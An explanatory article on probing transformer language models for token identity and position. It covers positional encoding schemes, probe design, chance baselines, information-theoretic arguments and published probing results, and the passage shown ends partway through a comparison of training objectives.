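# Probing transformers for token identity and position: what a successful classifier shows

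## What it means for a network to encode a token's identity and position

A probe is a small classifier or regression model that researchers train on a neural network's internal activations to predict some property of the network's input. The network's weights stay fixed during this training. If the probe predicts the property well on inputs it wasn't trained on, researchers commonly conclude that the network "encodes" the property. Belinkov (2021) suggests in *Probing Classifiers* that the method may have first been used in 2015, when Köhn and, separately, Gupta and colleagues trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties. Probing has since become a common way to analyse language models.

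The two simplest properties to look for in a language model are a token's identity (which word, part of a word or punctuation mark it is) and its position in the text. Both can be read directly from the text, so nobody has to label them by hand. But a network can encode both properties for reasons unrelated to what it learned, and a probe will still score well.

### From text to hidden states

Nearly all current language models are transformers, an architecture that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* in 2017. Before the model runs, a separate program splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. A token's identity is its entry in that vocabulary, and its position is its index in the input, counted from the start. If every word of "the cat saw the dog" is one token, the first and fourth tokens are both "the", so they have the same identity but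 different positions.

The model first replaces each token with its embedding, a row of d numbers looked up in an embedding matrix that has one row for each vocabulary entry. We write e_t for the embedding of vocabulary entry t. The value of d can range from the hundreds in small models to the tens of thousands in large ones. The rows start out random, and training adjusts them along with all the other weights.

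From then on the model holds one vector per token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The vector for one token after a given layer is that token's hidden state. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write each layer as two additions, which in simplified notation are:

m = h + Attn(h and the hidden states of earlier tokens)

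h′ = m + FFN(m)

Here h is the token's hidden state before the layer and h′ is its hidden state after. Attn is the attention block, which moves information between tokens. FFN is the feed-forward block, which applies two weight matrices, with a nonlinear function between them, to each token separately.

Because each layer only adds to the vector, researchers call the sequence of a token's hidden states across layers the residual stream. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe the stream at any depth as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. According to them, information that one layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it, and they saw hints that some components do remove information. This matters for probing because the token's embedding is still one of the terms in the sum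 at the last layer, whether or not any layer after the first used it.

Attention works through three vectors. For each token, an attention head multiplies the hidden state by three learned matrices to get a query q, a key k and a value v. The score between the token at position i and the token at position j is

s_ij = q_i · k_j / √d_h

where d_h is the length of the query and key vectors, often 64 or 128. A softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1. The head then takes the average of the value vectors under those weights, projects it back to length d and adds it to the stream of token i. In models that predict the next token, a causal mask restricts the average to positions j ≤ i, so that each token attends only to itself and to earlier tokens.

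Most current models normalise the hidden state before each block. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the vector's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation and then applies a learned scale and shift. RMSNorm, a common variant, divides by the root mean square without subtracting the mean. Both remove the hidden state's overall length from the block's input, but the residual stream keeps it. A probe on the raw stream can therefore use a difference in length that is unavailable to the next block.

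### How position enters

In the attention formula, the indices i and j only label the tokens. Without a mask or a position signal, reordering the input therefore reorders the output in the same way. Li (2026), in *Position Encoding in Transformers*, writes this as Attn(PX) = P Attn(X), where X is the matrix of token vectors and P is any reordering of its rows. The token "dog" would get the same vector in "dog bites man" as in "man bites dog".

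Designers therefore supply position in some other way. *ConvPE* (2026) sorts the methods into five families, including one that supplies no position signal. For a probe, the important difference is whether a method puts the signal into the hidden state or only into the attention computation.

The original transformer put it into the hidden state. Each position i has its own vector p_i, and the model adds that vector to the token embedding before the first layer:

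x = e_t + p_i

In some models p_i is a row in a second learned table, which has one row per position up to a fixed maximum. In others it comes from a formula. The sinusoidal formula sets coordinates 2k and 2k+1 of p_i to sin(iθ_k) and cos(iθ_k), where θ_k = 10000^(−2k/d). Each pair of coordinates behaves like a clock hand that turns by θ_k radians per token. In Li's example with d = 8, the four hands turn by 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 radians per token, so they complete a circle about every 6, 63, 628 and 6,283 tokens. The fast hands distinguish neighbouring positions, and the slow ones distinguish distant stretches of text.

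Press, Smith and Lewis (2021), in *Train Short, Test Long*, proposed a scheme that leaves the embeddings alone. Their method, ALiBi (Attention with Linear Biases), subtracts a penalty from each attention score in proportion to distance:

s_ij = q_i · k_j / √d_h − m(i − j)

The slope m differs from head to head and is fixed during training. With eight heads, the slopes are 1/2, 1/4 and so on down to 1/256. A token ten places back therefore loses 5 points in the steepest head and about 0.04 in the shallowest. Because the softmax exponentiates the scores, losing 5 points cuts a token's weight by a factor of about 150 relative to an equally good match at distance zero. The older bias in Google's T5 model uses a learned number for each range of distances instead of a fixed slope.

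Rotary position embedding, or RoPE, which Su, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *RoFormer*, introduced, also acts inside attention. It splits each query and key into pairs of coordinates and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. If R(φ) is a rotation by the angle φ, a query at position m turns by mθ and a key at position n by nθ, and their dot product becomes

(R(mθ)q) · (R(nθ)k) = q · R((n − m)θ)k

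The score depends on the content of the two tokens and on their relative position, n − m. RoPE rotates the queries and keys but not the values, from which the head builds its output, and it adds no position vector to the residual stream.

Press and colleagues conclude that under the rotary scheme the layer outputs contain no *explicit* position information. The word "explicit" matters because the attention weights depend on distance, so the weighted average they produce can also depend on position. Li points out that a single rotated query depends on absolute position, which cancels only in the dot product of a query and a key. A probe fitted to rotated queries or keys will therefore read position that the architecture added by formula, even though the hidden state that entered the layer may hold none.

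The last option is to provide no position signal, which is usually called NoPE. A NoPos model is a transformer trained this way throughout. Its only remaining source of position information is the causal mask, which lets the first token average over only itself and the hundredth over a hundred tokens. Probes on such models have found that this difference is enough for position information to reach later layers.

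Almost no open models still use the additive scheme. Sebastian Raschka's *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison* (April 2026 version) describes a general move from absolute to rotary embeddings. Li's survey, which covers work up to 7 August 2026, lists only GPT-2 and GPT-3 as adding position vectors to the input. Raschka names Llama, Qwen, GPT-OSS, DeepSeek and GLM-4.5 among the typical users of rotary embeddings. Some earlier open models used ALiBi, and *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) names MPT and BLOOM as examples.

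| Scheme | Where position enters | First hidden state | Open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned or sinusoidal vectors | Token embedding | e_t + p_i | GPT-2 |
| ALiBi | Attention scores | e_t | BLOOM, MPT |
| RoPE | Queries and keys, every layer | e_t | Llama 3, Qwen3, GPT-OSS |
| RoPE in some layers only | Queries and keys, those layers | e_t | SmolLM3, Tiny Aya, Arcee Trinity |
| No explicit signal | Causal mask and the layers around it | e_t | Kimi K3 |

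Recent designs have been moving toward the lower rows. According to Sebastian Raschka, SmolLM3 omits RoPE in every fourth layer. Tiny Aya uses RoPE only in its sliding-window layers, where a token attends to a limited stretch of recent text, and gives its global layers no positional signal. Kimi K3 has no RoPE anywhere, but it is not a plain NoPos model because its global attention layers alternate with Kimi Delta Attention layers, whose built-in decay favours recent tokens. Dawes, Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention*, argue that such local layers leave some information about relative distance in the residual stream, which the global layers can then use. The developers of closed models such as GPT-4 have not published their positional schemes. A result about position in GPT-2 may not carry over to any of the newer designs.

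### The first hidden state

Here, the first hidden state is the vector that enters the first layer. Most of what a probe can find in it follows from simple algebra.

In a model with RoPE, ALiBi or no position signal, x is just the token's embedding, e_t. A linear probe, which computes only weighted sums of the coordinates, gives each vocabulary entry v a score w_v · x + b_v and picks the entry with the highest score. We can identify the token without fitting the probe, by setting w_v = e_v and b_v = −|e_v|²/2. The score then equals (|x|² − |x − e_v|²)/2, which is largest for the entry whose embedding is nearest to x. Since x = e_t, that entry is t, and the probe is always right as long as no two rows of the embedding matrix are equal. This holds for a matrix of random numbers as well as for a trained one.

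An additive scheme adds the position vector p_i to the token embedding e_t, so x differs from e_t by p_i. The same probe still gives the right answer whenever p_i is shorter than half the distance from e_t to its nearest neighbour in the embedding matrix. A fitted probe can work with longer position vectors because it can learn to discount the directions along which they vary.

For position under an additive scheme, p_i is now the signal and e_t the disturbance. Some function recovers both exactly unless two different pairs of token and position give the same sum. With 50,000 vocabulary entries and 1,000 positions there are 50 million sums, and in a space of several hundred dimensions two are very unlikely to coincide. A *linear* probe also needs directions in which the position vectors vary more than the token embeddings do, and neighbouring positions are harder to separate because their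 sinusoidal vectors are similar. Elhage and colleagues found that in models with large d the token embeddings concentrate in a relatively small fraction of the dimensions. This suggests that such directions exist, but how accurately a linear probe recovers position still has to be measured.

All other schemes leave position out of the first hidden state. The token "the" has the same vector there at position 5 as at position 500, so no probe, however large, can distinguish the two. A probe can still use token identity to estimate position, since a start-of-text marker always comes first, for instance, and some words appear more often near the beginnings of documents. If a position probe on the input to a RoPE model beats the best guess from token identity alone, the code has a bug, perhaps an index that points to the first layer's output instead of its input.

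A high probe score for token identity or position at this point is not evidence of learning, because it results from the lookup and the addition, which were both in place before training began.

### Four things "encodes" can mean

Belinkov observes that studies have taken good probing results to show the *quality*, *readability* or *usability* of a representation, often without defining any of these words. For token identity and position it helps to separate four claims, here in order of rising strength:

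1. Some function recovers the property from the hidden state.
2. A simple classifier recovers it.
3. Training put it there or kept it there.
4. The network uses it.

Claim 1 is about information in the technical sense. If z is the property and h the hidden state, the mutual information I(z; h) is the amount by which knowing h reduces uncertainty about z, and fitting a probe estimates that amount. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that one should use the most complex probe available, since it gives the best estimate. Success on fresh inputs with a probe of any size is enough to support claim 1, and so is a proof like the ones above. Failure is only weak evidence against it, because a better probe might have succeeded. The claim is also easy to satisfy, since a plain list of token numbers satisfies it perfectly with no network involved.

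Claim 2 limits the probe, usually to a linear one. A linear probe is convenient, and it also comes close to what the next block of the transformer could extract in a single step, because each block takes its input from the residual stream through a linear projection. The evidence for the claim is accuracy on held-out data, reported with the class of probe and the baseline it beat. Belinkov gives the example of a score of 87.8, which cannot be judged high or low without a comparison. The evidence must also show that the probe reads the property from the hidden state and has not memorised its training examples, a risk that grows with the size of the probe. A property that passes these checks is *decodable* from the hidden state, by that class of probe and above that baseline.

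Supporting claim 3 requires a comparison with a second network that has the same architecture but random weights. Belinkov cites several studies in which probes extracted significant information from random features. We should strongly expect the same for identity and position, because the argument about the first hidden state does not depend on training and the embedding remains a term of the sum at every depth. "Put there" fits a property that is absent from the first hidden state and becomes more readable in the trained network than in the random one. "Kept there" fits a property that is present from the start and survives to a depth at which the random network has lost it. The comparison can also show that training made a property harder to read.

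Even clear evidence for claim 3 does not show that the property serves any purpose. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy built training sets in which every example had the same value of the property under study, so representing it could not help a model with its task. Probes could still recover the property from models trained on these sets.

A probe alone cannot establish claim 4, the one that readers of probing papers most often want. The experimenter trains the probe after the network, and this second step does not involve the network's own predictions. Comparisons between probe scores and behaviour have given mixed results. Lovering and colleagues found that models tended to make predictions in line with the properties that were easy to extract from them, whereas Tamkin and colleagues found a mismatch between the features that probed well and those that mattered when they fine-tuned the model.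 Testing claim 4 requires an intervention. The experimenter removes the property from the hidden state (ablation), or replaces all or part of the hidden state with one from another input (activation patching), and observes the output. A drop in performance is weak evidence, since almost any damage to a hidden state causes one. The output should change in the way we would expect if the network used the property. For example, if the experimenter replaces a token's position information with that of another position, the model should continue as if the token were there.

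The claims are ordered by how much a reader would like to conclude from each, but a later claim does not always imply the earlier ones. Claims 1, 2 and 4 hold for token identity in the first hidden state. Claim 4 holds because swapping one embedding for another there is the same as giving the network a different token. Claim 3 fails because an untrained network holds the same information in the same form. A network might well also use a property that it stores in a form no linear probe can read. Claim 4 would then be true, but a study that stopped at claim 2 would report that the property was missing.

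## Building the probe and working out what chance would score

To probe for token identity or position, an experimenter needs hidden states paired with their correct labels. The text fully determines both labels, so a perfect score is possible in principle. The highest possible score is less clear for properties such as part of speech, and Belinkov notes that researchers have used human performance or the best published result instead. The score expected by chance is harder to work out, even for identity and position, because it depends on the target, the test data and the metric.

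### Setting up the experiment

The experimenter usually fits a separate probe at each layer, counting the first hidden state as layer 0. The tokens, the form of the probe and the training settings should be the same at every layer, so that any difference in score comes from the hidden states. The score can also depend on whether the probe receives the raw residual stream or the normalised vector that enters the next block, and on whether the experimenter first rescales the coordinates, since a few extreme values can dominate the fit.

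The next choice is whether the probe predicts position as a class (one of L places) or as a number. With 512 places and d = 768, a linear classifier has about 394,000 parameters, while a linear regression has 769. The regression works only if some weighted sum of the coordinates rises steadily with position. Slow sinusoidal coordinates come close to this over a few hundred places, but a network could also store position in a form that a linear classifier can read and a linear regression can't.

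A large vocabulary is a problem when probing for token identity. A linear classifier over 50,000 entries with d = 768 has 38 million weights, and rare entries may never appear in the training data. One remedy is to keep only the thousand most common tokens, which makes the task easier and changes the chance level. Another is to fit a linear map from the hidden state to the token's original embedding and take the nearest entry in the embedding matrix as the answer. This map has about 590,000 weights regardless of vocabulary size.

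The experimenter should then split the data by document. Under a causal mask, a hidden state depends only on the text so far, so two files that open with the same licence notice produce identical hidden states throughout the notice. A random split of individual tokens would put copies of the same vector in both the training and test sets. Removing duplicated passages helps for the same reason. Tuning the probe requires a third set of documents. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, point out that an earlier study reported scores on the same data it used to decide when to stop training the probe, and they consider scores on a separate test set more reliable.

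A split by document still leaves most token types (distinct vocabulary entries) in both halves. When a label depends only on the type, a lookup table is enough to predict it. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) describes a "probe" with no learned weights that returns the label each type had in training and guesses the most common label for new types. To test whether a network encodes position in the same way for all tokens, the experimenter should train on some types and test on others. This split doesn't work for an identity classifier, which has no trained weights for types missing from the training set, but it does work for the map to embeddings. If we fit the map on 40,000 entries and it finds the right entry for the other 10,000, it has captured how the layer transforms embeddings in general.

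In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) compared common types of probe on ELMo, a language model built from recurrent networks. Their linear probe computes softmax(Ah + b), where A holds one row of weights per class. Their multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) add one or two hidden layers of nonlinear units. On part-of-speech tagging, the linear probe scored 97.2 percent and the one-layer MLP 97.3. They then assigned each word type a random tag, which a probe can only memorise, and the linear probe scored 71.2 percent and the MLP 92.8. Cutting the MLP's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered its score on random tags to 80.6 percent, while its score on the real task fell by only 0.1 points. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and was then the most popular way to constrain probes, had no consistent effect.

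A linear probe is therefore a sensible default. If an MLP does much better, its result and size are also worth reporting.

### What guessing scores

If every test window has L tokens and every position is equally common, any fixed or random guess about position is right 1/L of the time. The mean absolute error, however, depends on how the guess is made. Distances from the midpoint are spread evenly from 0 to L/2, so always guessing the midpoint gives a mean absolute error of about L/4. Guessing at random gives (L² − 1)/(3L), or about L/3.

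| Metric for position | Guess | Formula | L = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Any | 1/L | 0.2% |
| Share within 5 places | Midpoint | about 11/L | 2.1% |
| Mean absolute error | Midpoint | L/4 | 128 places |
| Mean absolute error | Random | about L/3 | 171 places |
| Cross-entropy | Equal probabilities | log₂ L | 9 bits |

Always guessing the midpoint is a better baseline for the error than guessing at random, because a probe with a mean error of 150 places beats random guessing but does worse than the midpoint.

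These figures change if some positions are more common than others. If half the documents have 100 tokens and half have 500, each of the first hundred positions is twice as common as each later one, and always guessing the same position can be right once in 300 tokens instead of once in 500. Cutting the text into windows of exactly L tokens makes every position equally common. Starting the windows at random points in the documents also stops the probe from using titles and opening phrases to infer position.

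Chance scores also vary from sample to sample. With 10,000 test tokens and 512 positions, independent random guesses give about 20 correct answers, with a standard deviation of 4.4. An accuracy of 0.28 percent, or 28 correct answers, is therefore only about two standard deviations above chance, although it is almost one and a half times the expected score.

For token identity, 1 divided by the vocabulary size is far too low a baseline, because some tokens are much more common than others. If commas make up 5 percent of the test tokens, a probe that always answers "comma" scores 5 percent. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that is 2,500 times the score of a uniform guess. The right baseline for accuracy is the most common token's share of the test set. An experimenter can also compute accuracy separately for each token type and average the results, so that a probe that always gives the same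 answer scores only 1 divided by the number of types.

The same correction applies to cross-entropy. Guessing uniformly over K classes gives a cross-entropy of log₂ K bits per label, but guessing in proportion to the class frequencies lowers it to the entropy of those frequencies. For the 16 parts of speech in the English data of Pimentel and colleagues, the uniform guess gives 4 bits and the frequency-based guess gives 3.61. Token frequencies are far more uneven, so the gap is wider for token identity.

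Even a score well above the most common token's share may come from context, since earlier words make many tokens predictable. A stricter baseline for identity is a probe given only the hidden state of the *preceding* token, and therefore no access to the token itself.

### A linear probe worked by hand

Take a model that adds position vectors to its embeddings, so that x = e_t + p_i. Let the probe score each position j by the dot product p_j · x and answer with the highest-scoring position. The score has two parts:

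p_j · x = p_j · p_i + p_j · e_t

The term p_j · p_i is the signal, and it is largest when j = i if all position vectors have the same length, as sinusoidal ones do. The term p_j · e_t is interference from the token.

As a small example, let d = 3, with six positions whose vectors have length 1 and a third coordinate of 0. The embedding of "cat" is (0.05, 0.05, 0.9) and that of "dog" is (−0.2, 0.3, 0.9). The table shows the scores when each word is at position 3.

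| j | p_j | Signal p_j · p_3 | Score, "cat" | Score, "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| 2 | (0.96, 0.28, 0) | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| 3 | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 1.00 | **1.07** | 1.02 |
| 4 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.96 | 1.03 | **1.08** |
| 5 | (0.28, 0.96, 0) | 0.80 | 0.86 | 1.03 |
| 6 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.90 |

The probe gives the correct position for "cat" and is one place off for "dog". The large third coordinate of both embeddings doesn't affect the probe's answer, because every position vector is zero there. Only the part of an embedding that overlaps with the position vectors interferes with the prediction.

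We can say exactly when the answer flips. A wrong position j beats the true position i when

p_j · e_t − p_i · e_t > p_i · p_i − p_i · p_j

For vectors of equal length, the right-hand side is |p_i − p_j|²/2. Dividing both sides by |p_i − p_j| shows that the embedding's component in the direction from p_i to p_j must exceed half the distance between them. The embedding of "dog" has a component of 0.35 in the direction from p_3 to p_4, and half the distance is 0.14, so position 4 beats position 3. In the direction from p_3 to p_6, the component is 0.31 and half the distance is 0.45, so position 6 does not beat position 3.

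Neighbouring positions have similar vectors, so a small overlap is enough to make the probe confuse them, and larger mistakes require more overlap. If we move "dog" through positions 1 to 6, the probe predicts 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 6. Its accuracy is one in six, the same as chance, but its mean absolute error is 0.83 places, compared with 1.5 for always guessing the midpoint. Accuracy alone would therefore suggest that the probe had found no information about position.

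The same thing happens at realistic sizes. For sinusoidal vectors with d = 512, the cosine similarity is about 0.97 between neighbours and 0.68 between positions ten apart. The token's component in the wrong direction must exceed about 12 percent of the position vector's length to move the answer to a neighbour, and about 40 percent to move it ten positions. Suppose a probe over 512 positions gives answers spread evenly within five positions of the truth. It is right only 9 percent of the time, but its mean error is 2.7 positions, against a chance level of 128. Position results should therefore include both accuracy and mean error.

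A fitted probe can discount directions in which embeddings vary a lot, and its bias terms can cancel the average interference. It can't remove interference in the directions that distinguish the position vectors from one another. In later layers, anything the blocks have added to the residual stream can also interfere.

### Why the probe has to be simple

Pimentel and colleagues favour the most complex probe for estimating mutual information, and one might follow them if interference limits a linear probe. But their argument implies that the mutual information for identity and position is known before the experiment starts.

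By the data-processing inequality, processing data can't add information about a label. A hidden state h is computed from the text s, so for any property z, the mutual information satisfies I(z; h) ≤ I(z; s). If some function also recovers the text from h, the inequality holds in the other direction too, so the hidden state contains exactly as much information about z as the text does.

Such a function exists if every position in every sentence has a unique hidden state. Pimentel and colleagues assume this for BERT, a transformer whose tokens attend in both directions, and they ignore the limited precision of computer arithmetic. They call the assumption mild because there are only countably many sentences but uncountably many vectors. Vectors drawn at random would never coincide, but a network computes its hidden states by a fixed rule, and some rules give different positions the same hidden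 state, as in the transformer with neither a causal mask nor a position signal.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, replace the assumption with a proof for causal models. A map is injective if it never sends two different inputs to the same output. They consider the map from a prompt to the hidden state of its last token and show that it is injective with probability one over the random initial weights. The proof has three steps:

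1. For two different prompts, the squared distance between their final states is a real-analytic function of the weights, meaning that a convergent power series describes it around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of volume zero.
2. It isn't zero everywhere, because one can choose weights that separate the prompts. If they differ in their last token or in length, the network can pass on just the token embedding plus the position vector. If they differ earlier, an attention head can copy the first token that differs.
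3. Random initial weights almost surely miss a set of volume zero, and a gradient step can't squeeze a region of positive volume into one. The result therefore survives any finite number of training steps.

Under a causal mask, the hidden state at position i is also the final hidden state of the prompt that ends at i, and that prompt determines its last token and its length. If the map from prompts to final hidden states is injective at a layer, some function therefore recovers token identity and position from every hidden state at that layer.

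The theorem requires a finite vocabulary and context length, smooth components, initial weights from a distribution with a density, and step sizes between 0 and 1. Nikolaou and colleagues checked the activation functions of 18 well-known models and found all of them real-analytic. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extends the result to each layer separately but notes that the proof does not cover clipped gradients or low-precision weight updates, both common in practice.

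For position, the second step also requires the model to add position vectors to the embeddings, and most current models don't. Consider a model with RoPE and the prompts "a" and "a a". In the second prompt, attention averages two identical value vectors. Because the attention weights sum to 1, the average is that same vector whatever the weights are. The same happens in every later layer, so both prompts end in the same final state whatever the model's parameters are. No probe can recover position from a run of one repeated token in such a model, or in one that uses ALiBi or NoPos. A start-of-text marker normally removes the problem, because each further copy of the token then changes how attention is split between the marker and the copies. Position can therefore be unrecoverable when the probing data omit that marker.

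Coincidences seem to be absent on ordinary text. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the final states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no pair closer than their threshold of 10⁻⁶ in any model or layer. Rounding can still create coincidences because, as *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) and others observe, real activations are finite-precision numbers. Von Strauss found none in Llama 3 and Qwen models at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits, but rounding to 4 bits produced a modest number, mostly in deeper layers.

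Apart from such exceptions, the best possible probe with unlimited training data would score 100 percent at every layer, so its score couldn't distinguish a layer where the token is easy to decode from one that scrambles it. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) therefore treats the presence of the input as settled and the geometry of the recoverable signal as the open question.

The presence of information in a hidden state implies little about how easily the next layer can use it. In an extreme case, Nikolaou and colleagues built an algorithm, SIPIT, that reconstructs a prompt from the hidden states at all its positions. It works from left to right, running the model on candidate tokens and keeping the one whose hidden state matches. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens without an error, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average. But SIPIT uses the entire language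 model to do this, so its success doesn't suggest that the next layer could read the token in one step.

In the same study, the closest two final states in the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B were 0.001 apart. A linear probe needs a weight vector of length at least 1,000 for its scores on those states to differ by 1, and noise of size 0.001 would be enough to make it confuse them. Since the layer is already known to contain the information, limiting the probe makes it a test of how the layer arranges that information.

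Pimentel and colleagues accept much of this. They write that a perfect probe would reveal facts about language and nothing about the representation, and they urge researchers to define *ease of extraction* instead. Their own experiments support this. In theory, BERT's hidden states contain at least as much information about parts of speech as a word's type alone. Yet in six of eleven languages, the estimate from BERT was lower than the one from fastText, a set of fixed word vectors, because the probes had to learn from limited data.

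### Measuring ease in bits

Voita and Titov measure how easily a probe can predict labels from hidden states using minimum description length, which values a regularity in data by the number of bits it saves in transmission. In their setup, Alice has the hidden states and the labels, Bob has only the hidden states, and Alice must send him the labels in as few bits as possible. A probe that assigns probability p to the correct label lets her send that label in −log₂ p bits. But Bob doesn't have the probe, so the total must also include the bits needed to convey it.

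Their *online code* pays for the probe indirectly. Alice sends a first block of labels at the uniform rate of log₂ K bits each. Both then train the same probe on that block, and she uses it to send the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far, and continue until Bob has all the labels. The total is

codelength = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(z | h)

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, the sum runs over all later labels, and each probability comes from a probe trained on the earlier blocks only. In their experiments the first block was 0.1 percent of the data, and the portion already sent roughly doubled at every step.

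Suppose we probe two layers for position with K = 512 and 8,000 tokens, in blocks of 1,000, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000. The uniform code uses 72,000 bits. At layer A, the probe uses 2, 1 and 0.5 bits per label in the later blocks, for a total of 9,000 + 2,000 + 2,000 + 2,000 = 15,000 bits. At layer B, it uses 6, 3 and 0.5 bits per label, for a total of 23,000. The probes end up equally good, but layer B's codelength is longer because its probe takes more examples to get there.

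The *variational code* charges for the weights directly. It treats each weight as a probability distribution and adds the divergence of these distributions from a prior that Alice and Bob have agreed on:

codelength = KL(β ‖ α) − E_β[Σ log₂ p(z | h)]

Here α is the prior, β is the distribution over weights after training, and E_β is the average over β. KL(β ‖ α), measured in bits, is small when the probe can do the task with few or imprecise weights. This version shows how large a probe the task needs, but it requires a special training procedure, while the online code works with an ordinary probe.

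Voita and Titov tested both codes on ELMo. At layer 0, their MLP scored 93.7 percent on parts of speech and 96.3 percent on random tags for each word type, so accuracy made the random tags look better encoded. The online code reversed that order, with 173 kilobits for parts of speech and 302 for random tags. When they repeated the comparison with ten probe sizes, accuracy gave the wrong order for eight of them and codelength for none. Codelength also separated layers that accuracy could not. On parts of speech, layers 1 and 2 scored 97.5 and 97.3 percent with one random seed and 97.4 and 97.5 percent with another. Their online codes, 96 and 115 kilobits, were clearly different and stable across seeds.

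Using codelength still requires choosing a probe, because the result depends on the probe's form, the data and the training procedure. Codelength is useful for comparing layers under identical settings, but a single value is not very informative. For token identity, it also needs a restricted vocabulary. A token that first appears late in the transmission takes many bits to encode at any layer, since no earlier block contained it, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 entries such tokens could account for much of the total. Keeping only tokens that occur several times in the first block avoids this, as long as the experimenter uses the same tokens and blocks at every layer.

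## What probes recover about token identity

A linear probe can read a token's identity from the first hidden state with little or no error. Later layers add other information, and in most models that researchers have probed, identity becomes harder to read with depth. How quickly this happens depends on what the model learned to predict and on whether the token ends a longer word. The tests also differ in difficulty, since the probe has to pick the token out of its own sentence in some and out of the whole vocabulary in others, so their percentages aren't directly comparable.

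### Finding a token within its own text

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, asked whether one can trace each hidden state in BERT back to the input vector it started from. They used BERT-Base, which has 12 layers and hidden states of 768 numbers. Let x_i be the first hidden state at position i, and h_i the hidden state at the same position after some later layer. They count h_i as identifiable if a learned map g brings it closer to x_i than to the input vector of any other token in the same text:

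distance(g(h_i), x_i) < distance(g(h_i), x_j) for every j ≠ i

The identifiability rate is the percentage of tokens that meet this condition.

For each layer, they fitted a linear map and an MLP with one hidden layer of 1,000 units. The data were 408 sentence pairs averaging 58 tokens per pair, and no text appeared in both the training and test sets. They tried straight-line distance and cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between two vectors. As a baseline, they looked up the nearest input vector without any map.

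Without a map, hidden states stayed close to their own input vectors up to layer 4, after which the rate of correct identification fell steadily. With a linear map and cosine distance, the rate was 93 percent at layer 12, compared with 1.7 percent for guessing. The MLP did about as well under cosine distance, so its extra capacity added almost nothing. Rates were lower with straight-line distance, where the MLP reached 82 percent at layer 11. It reached 80 percent with four-fifths of the training data, so more data would probably not have closed the gap with cosine distance.

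Brunner and colleagues conjecture that BERT stores most identity information in the angle of the hidden state, because cosine distance performed better. BERT's architecture makes this likely, since it normalises the hidden state *after* each block and so limits how much the length can differ between tokens. In most current models the lengths can vary freely, so the finding may not carry over to them.

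The 93 percent rate is also much easier to reach because the lookup chooses among only about 58 candidates, rather than all of the roughly 30,000 entries in BERT's vocabulary. Suppose that each wrong candidate has the same independent chance q of lying closer than the right one. With 57 wrong candidates, a rate of 93 percent means that (1 − q)^57 = 0.93, so q is about 1 in 800. To reach the same rate against the whole vocabulary, q would have to be about 1 in 400,000. Real candidates are neither independent nor equally close, but the whole vocabulary is probably even harder in one way, because it contains similar words, such as "walks" and "walked", that rarely appear in the same sentence.

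In BERT, x_i combines the token's embedding with a position vector and a vector that marks which of the two sentences the token belongs to. A map could therefore find the right candidate from its place in the text without identifying the word. Brunner and colleagues point to earlier evidence that BERT discards much of its positional information after layer 3, and conclude that position can't be the only cue. But the sentence pairs came from a collection of paraphrases, and many words occur in both sentences of a pair. One pair has "long-term growth strategy" in each sentence. Only the position and sentence vectors distinguish the two copies, so the 93 percent score measures identity and place together. Looking up e_t instead of x_i would test identity separately.

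Maps fitted at a late layer transferred to earlier layers better than the reverse. The layer-1 map identified fewer than 70 percent of tokens at layers 11 and 12. The layer-12 map identified 94 percent at its own layer and more than that at almost every earlier layer. Perhaps the layer-12 map relies on directions that encode the token's identity at every layer, while the layer-1 map also uses directions that later layers fill with other information.

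The same study measured how strongly each hidden state responds to small changes in each input vector. After the first layer, the token's own input accounted for a median of 31 percent of the total response. This fell to 14 percent after layer 6 and 11 percent after layer 12. In the last two layers, another token had the largest share in 30 percent of cases, yet the linear map failed on only about 7 percent of tokens at layer 12. A linear map can therefore recover a token's identity even when the token accounts for only a small part of the hidden state.

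### How the training objective changes the result

BERT was trained to fill in missing words, which encourages a model to keep track of the word at each position more than next-word prediction does. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, isolated this effect by training three transformers with the same architecture, training text and initial weights but different objectives: a left-to-right language model, a masked language model like BERT, and a translation model. They examined only the translation model's encoder, the part that reads the source sentence. Each model had six layers and hidden states of 512 numbers.

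Their main test of identity compared nearest neighbours instead of training a probe. They chose 100 random word types from the 5,000 most common and collected hidden states from 1,000 occurrences of each. To each word's set they added 9,000 hidden states of tokens a model might confuse with it, which were the ten tokens with the closest embeddings. For "is", these would include "are", "was" and "were". For each hidden state of the original word, they measured the share of its nearest neighbours among the 10,000 that belonged to the same word. Randomly chosen neighbours would give a share of 10 percent.

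| Objective | What the top hidden state must provide | Identity from the bottom layer to the top |
|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | A prediction of the next token | Falls steadily |
| Translation | Material for the decoder to translate | Falls much less |
| Masked | A prediction of the token at the same position | Falls, then recovers near the top |

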